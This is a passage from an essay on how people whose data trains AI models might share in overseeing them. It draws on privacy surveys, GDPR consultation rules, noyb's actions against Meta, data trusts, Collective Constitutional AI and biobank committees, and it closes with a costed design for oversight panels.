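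The two Australian results differ by 22 percentage points, though the same people answered both questions. One question was about what is acceptable and the other about what is fair and reasonable, and people tolerate many things they consider unfair. In Canada, worry about AI training is hard to separate from worry about privacy in general. The 88% concerned about AI training falls between the 87% concerned about companies using their information for decisions about jobs, loans or insurance and the 92% concerned about companies selling or sharing it. Still, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) cites the 42% who are extremely concerned as a sign that the issue matters greatly to Canadians.

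The Australians also chose the conditions they considered essential before an organization uses AI to make a decision that might affect them. The most common choice was the right to have a human review the decision (81%), followed by a ban on training external AI systems on their information without consent (76%) and the ability to challenge the decision (72%). Jonas, whom Fjell ranked near the bottom without having trained on his data, would probably rank these conditions in the same order.

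People's actions often don't match what they say. OAIC's *Privacy attitudes and experiences in Australia* (2026), a summary of the survey, reports that 69% often or always agree to privacy policies without reading most of them. While 64% had been concerned about how an organization handled their information, only 12% had raised it with the organization. The reasons people gave suggest that they kept quiet because complaining seemed futile or difficult, not because their concern was shallow. Of those who kept quiet, 56% thought that complaining wouldn't make a difference, 51% thought it would be too hard or take too long, and 40% didn't know how. Their doubts may well be justified, since only 9% of those who did complain said that the organization had resolved the issue to their satisfaction. More people use a remedy when it is easy. For example, three-quarters of the Canadians had changed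 the privacy settings on a social media account.

None of these questions asked people to accept a tradeoff for keeping their data out of AI training, such as giving up a better medical assistant or paying for a service that is now free. The questions were also about the use of data, and someone who wants their posts left out of a model may not want to spend evenings discussing how it should rank job applicants. The surveys are good evidence that companies train on people's data against their wishes, but weak evidence that those people want a role in overseeing the models.

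### Consultation before the data is used

European law already gives data subjects a modest oversight role. Before a company uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, it must write a data protection impact assessment. Article 35(9) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, requires the company to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate". The company decides when that is appropriate and doesn't have to follow the views it hears.

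The best count of how often this happens comes from the EU's own institutions, which follow a parallel law. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) covers 79 assessments that the institutions sent to their data protection supervisor. Three of them recorded any consultation with representatives of the data subjects. Some of the other institutions may have consulted representatives without recording it. But 37 of the 79 assessments failed to properly assess the risks to people's rights, which is their main purpose.

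Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026), in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries and found that they also thought these assessments neglected data subjects' interests. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, so the interviews can't show how common the neglect is. Consultation is probably harder still for a developer that scrapes the web, because nobody represents all the people whose posts it collects.

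The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) might make it harder to skip this step. The EDPB adopted the template for public consultation in March 2026. It has a field for the data subjects' views and another for how they took part. A company that didn't involve them has to explain why doing so was inappropriate or impossible. Using the template is voluntary, but regulators will recognize a blank field. Fjell's developer could fairly say that it can't reach the writers of 4 million posts, but it would have more trouble explaining why it never wrote to the forums' moderators.

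This kind of consultation takes little work, perhaps a few meetings and a questionnaire. It can change a plan before training starts, when changes are easiest. It is unclear whether it changes plans in practice, because the EU institutions' count records only whether a consultation took place.

### Associations that act for people

An association can act for people who don't know they are in a training set. The GDPR lets people authorize a nonprofit to complain on their behalf, and some countries let associations act without being asked. Under the EU's Collective Redress Directive, approved associations such as noyb can also seek an injunction to stop an unlawful practice.

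People have tried both routes with Meta's training plan. The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data* reports that noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries before Meta paused the plan in June 2024. But the Irish regulator had asked for the pause, so it is hard to say how much noyb's complaints contributed to it. Users got a delay and an easier way to object, but Meta went ahead with the training.

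The German consumer association that asked the Cologne court to stop the training got less. The law firm Freshfields (2025) notes that the court considered broad and representative European data essential for AI that suits Europe's languages and cultures. This reverses the contribution argument, because the more a model needs Europeans' posts as a group, the stronger the company's case for using them over the objections of any group that wants to withhold its posts.

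Objections and lawsuits can also come too late. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) warns that an objection can protect people from future training but can't reverse training that has already taken place. noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in 2025, but noyb's public register, which includes another case it filed in June 2026, still lists the injunction against Meta as "Planned", with no court or filing date. An injunction granted years after training would leave the existing models largely as they are, unless the court also ordered Meta to delete them.

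Damages could put more pressure on a company. noyb calculates that a hypothetical €500 for each of 274 million users would total about €137 billion. The association pays for its lawyers and may lose, while the people it represents usually pay nothing and don't choose its aims. An association can enforce only existing law, so it could challenge unlawful training on Ingrid's posts, but it couldn't make Fjell write better letters about seizures.

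### Data trusts and cooperatives

In a data trust, a steward manages data on behalf of the people it comes from. In a data cooperative, those people own the organization and vote on its decisions. Jernite and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement on a large scale in 2022, while a research project with over 1,000 participants from 60 countries was building a language model. Their Data Stewardship Organization would have let data subjects and rights holders share in decisions about collecting and using language data.

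Artists have tried the idea on a much smaller scale. Perry and colleagues describe the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative that began when a gallery closed in 2023 and returned its assets to its artists. Each studio keeps its own archive and holds backups for other studios. Members vote quarterly on who looks after the archive and on what terms, and the cooperative shares out a commission on sales once a year.

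The Choral Data Trust was designed for AI from the start. Fifteen British choirs recorded their singing for a dataset with the Serpentine, a London gallery, which appointed a data steward and drew up rules with legal advisers. Outside partners then trained models on the recordings for *The Call*, an exhibition by Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. The singers knew what they were recording and why, and had been told far more than the members of Hanne's forum.

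Even so, the choirs' control ended once the models were trained. They don't decide who may adapt the models, on what terms they circulate, or what happens to the models after the exhibition. The other projects that Perry and colleagues examined had the same limit. Contributors controlled where the files were stored, who could open them, and the terms for licensing, payment and withdrawal, but they didn't control the trained model. A TRANSFER member can withdraw a work from the archive, but not from a model that has already trained on it.

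A trust could try to close this gap by contract. Hanne's forum could license its posts to Fjell's developer on the condition that the developer not sell the resulting model to employers. That would protect Jonas better than a right for Ingrid to delete her own posts, but it would work only if the developer needed the licence. Creative Commons has proposed signals that let people ask for something similar, such as the open release of any model trained on their work. Perry and colleagues point out that these signals bind only developers who choose to honor them.

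Keeping such a scheme running mostly takes people's time. Someone has to maintain the archive, read the contracts and organize the votes, and Perry and colleagues warn that this kind of unpaid work falls to whoever can afford to do it. Organizing the writers of 4 million forum posts would be harder than organizing fifteen choirs, because the writers can't all meet in one room as the choirs can, and many of them stopped reading the forum years ago.

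### Te Hiku Media's speech data

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has avoided part of this problem by training its own models. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases, and collected about 300 hours of speech within about ten days. It used the recordings to build software that transcribes the language.

Te Hiku's licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori principle of guardianship, and Te Hiku treats itself as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. Others need its permission to use them, and the benefits are supposed to return to the Māori people. The speakers rely on Te Hiku, an institution many of them have known for decades, to decide who may use the data and how its own models work. They don't vote on each request.

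This is the strongest form of control among these examples, and it has produced working software. It is also expensive, because the community needs its own engineers and computers and has to turn down companies that would pay for the data. The licence covers only what Te Hiku holds, and OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model released in 2022, on audio from the web that included Māori. Perry and colleagues mention labels that attach a community's permissions to every copy of its data, but a scraper can ignore a label as easily as a request not to crawl.

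People with epilepsy would find this hard to copy. They have patients' associations, but most of them don't share a language, a region or a tradition of making decisions together, and some, like Jonas, tell nobody they have epilepsy.

### Public input on a model's behavior

In 2023 Anthropic tried to let the public write rules for a model directly, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked. A sample of 1,000 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, voted on candidate principles and could add their own. The organizers turned the principles with broad agreement into a "constitution", a set of written instructions, and trained a model to follow it.

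Anthropic reported that about half of the public's constitution overlapped with the one its staff had written. A model trained on the public version was about as capable as one trained on the company's version and showed less social bias in tests. But this was a research model, and the participants had no say in what the company sold.

Newer exercises have mostly kept the same form. OpenAI funded experiments in collecting public views, and in 2025 it compared the opinions of about 1,000 people from various countries with its written rules for its models. Where the two differed, the company chose which rules to change and which to leave alone.

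The participants in these projects took part as members of the public. Many must also have been in the training data, since most adults have left some trace online, but nobody chose them for that reason or asked them about it. This matters most for small groups. A representative sample of 1,000 would include fewer than ten people with epilepsy. If they all proposed that a model should never guess at illnesses, the principle would succeed only if hundreds of people with no experience of the problem agreed. Requiring broad agreement also tends to favor principles that few people would have opposed anyway. Anthropic, for example, left out principles on which the public was divided, such as whether a model should put the individual or the common good first.

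Suresh and colleagues reviewed this project and others like it and found that most only consulted people. Participants could comment on a model's behavior, but not on whether the company should build it, what data it should use or who should be allowed to deploy it. Suresh and colleagues don't count training on people's data as participation. They argue that general-purpose models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much affected people can shape them, and give two reasons for it.

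Developers have little to gain from sharing control, because they answer to shareholders and a community board might criticize them in public. People are also most useful when they discuss something they know. A teacher can say a great deal about the risks of a particular tutoring program in her own classroom, but much less about whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions" for a general-purpose model.

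Suresh and colleagues propose moving most participation to layers built on top of the general model. Organizations in one field, such as health care, would share data, audits and rules, and local groups would decide about particular products. For example, patients' organizations could pool recordings of different accents to improve a program that transcribes medical appointments, and each clinic would decide with its patients whether to use it. The examples are hypothetical, so there is no evidence yet on how well the scheme would work or what it would cost.

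Data subjects can probably contribute less to some decisions than to others. How to advise a patient about driving depends on national law and local roads, so nobody can settle it well for the whole world. Whether a model may make up crimes about private citizens doesn't depend on context in the same way. Arve Hjalmar Holmen could say something useful about that rule without knowing anything about the products that use the model.

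### Donors on biobank committees

Medical research has more experience with people whose data is useful to others. A biobank stores samples, genetic data and health records from thousands of donors, and researchers apply to use them. Scientists, doctors and lawyers traditionally decided on these applications, but some biobanks have since included donors in the decisions. Genomics England has a Participant Panel of patients and relatives who gave it their data, and some panel members sit on the committee that reviews access requests. In the United States, the Mayo Clinic added members of a community advisory board to the review of requests to its biobank.

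These donors have more power than almost anyone in the AI examples. They see a specific project before it starts, can ask what a drug company wants with the data, and help decide whether the project goes ahead. It is hard to tell how many decisions they have changed, because nobody knows what the same committee would have decided without them. Researchers may also drop a weak proposal when they know a patient will read it. A committee needs only a small staff, plus training and time for its lay members.

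Fjell's developer couldn't simply copy this. Biobank donors agreed to take part, and the biobank knows who they are, so it can invite them to join a panel. It also keeps control of the data and can judge each use separately. A developer trains a model once, then uses the same weights for every customer. If the weights are public, people can use them without submitting an application for review.

General-purpose models are starting to cause the same problem in medicine. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on brain recordings, some of which researchers collected decades ago for particular studies. Developers combine these with recordings from commercial headbands and adapt the trained models to new tasks with very little extra data. One model needed only five examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease.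 Suppose an access committee lets a developer train a model on epilepsy patients' brain recordings to detect seizures. A year later, someone could adapt that model to judge people's moods without any new application to the committee.

Hanley and colleagues suggest thinking about such data in terms of stewardship, dignity and collective governance, with less emphasis on ownership and copyright. An access committee that took this approach would approve a model and its later uses together. A hospital can still insist on this because it holds the recordings. Data subjects of a web-scraped model can't withhold their data, because the developer already has it.

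### A panel for a large developer

A large developer could combine the parts of these trials that seem to work. It can't identify most of the people in its data, and a single panel for everything the model does would be too general to be useful. So it would set up a separate panel for each sensitive field, such as health or hiring, and give each one a short list of powers.

The hiring panel might have 40 members. Half the seats would be for people whose data trained the model. The developer would publish a searchable list of its sources, and the forums on the list would invite their members to volunteer. The developer could also email invitations to users who had agreed to training. The other half would be for people whom the model judges, recruited through job centers, unions and patients' associations. An independent office would draw the names by lot from the volunteers. Ingrid could have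 a seat in the first half and Jonas in the second, and neither would need to prove that a particular post was in the training data.

Suppose Jonas suspects that the model marks applicants down for signs of epilepsy:

1. The panel orders a test from an outside laboratory. The developer has to give the laboratory access to the model.
2. The laboratory submits 1,000 pairs of job applications that are identical except for one sentence about a year without driving.
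3. If the sentence made no difference, the application containing it would rank lower in about 500 pairs, and chance would rarely push the number above 540. The laboratory finds 620.
4. The panel recommends that the model should not infer illnesses from job applications, and that the developer should forbid customers from asking it to.
5. The developer has 60 days to accept the recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing, together with the test results.
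6. If it refuses, a patients' association can take the published results to a regulator or a court.

Each part makes up for a weakness in another. The panel can notice problems that a regulator might never hear about, but it only advises, because 40 people can't claim to represent every applicant. The association can go to court but rarely has evidence from inside the company, which the panel's tests would supply. The same arrangement could test for exposure, such as by checking what the model writes about private citizens who have asked for the check.

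Paying 40 members €300 a day for eight days a year costs €96,000. Three staff members at €100,000 each and four tests at €25,000 each bring the total to about €500,000. Five panels would cost €2.5 million a year, less than 1% of the cost of developing a €300 million model. The money could go through a joint industry fund, like the one Huang and Siddarth propose for monitoring and auditing, to keep the developer from choosing its own critics.

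Developers would have some reason to agree to the panels. They could describe the panels in the EDPB's field for data subjects' views, and a court weighing a company's interests against people's rights might count the panels in the company's favor, as the Cologne court did with Meta's notices. But a company could run the panels just for the paperwork and reject every recommendation that costs it money. Suresh and colleagues mention the term "participation-washing" for this. Publishing the refusals would make the practice visible, but only a law or a contract could prevent it.

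The volunteers would also be unusual people. Only 12% of adults in Australia had raised a privacy concern with the organization responsible, and far fewer would give up eight days a year. Hanne's brother would never volunteer as a data subject, because he doesn't know he is in the training data. Drawing lots is fair only among volunteers, and few people with little free time or poor health would volunteer, even for pay. Joining a health panel could also reveal a member's illness, so some members would need to take part without being publicly named.

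The panels would have the least influence over pre-training. By the time a panel meets, the developer has already used the posts, so a recommendation to leave out patients' forums could take effect only in the next model trained from scratch. If the developer has released the weights, a company that doesn't like a restriction can remove it or keep using an older copy. The hiring panel would therefore work best for a model that employers can use only through the developer's service, where the developer can change the model's behavior for all of them.
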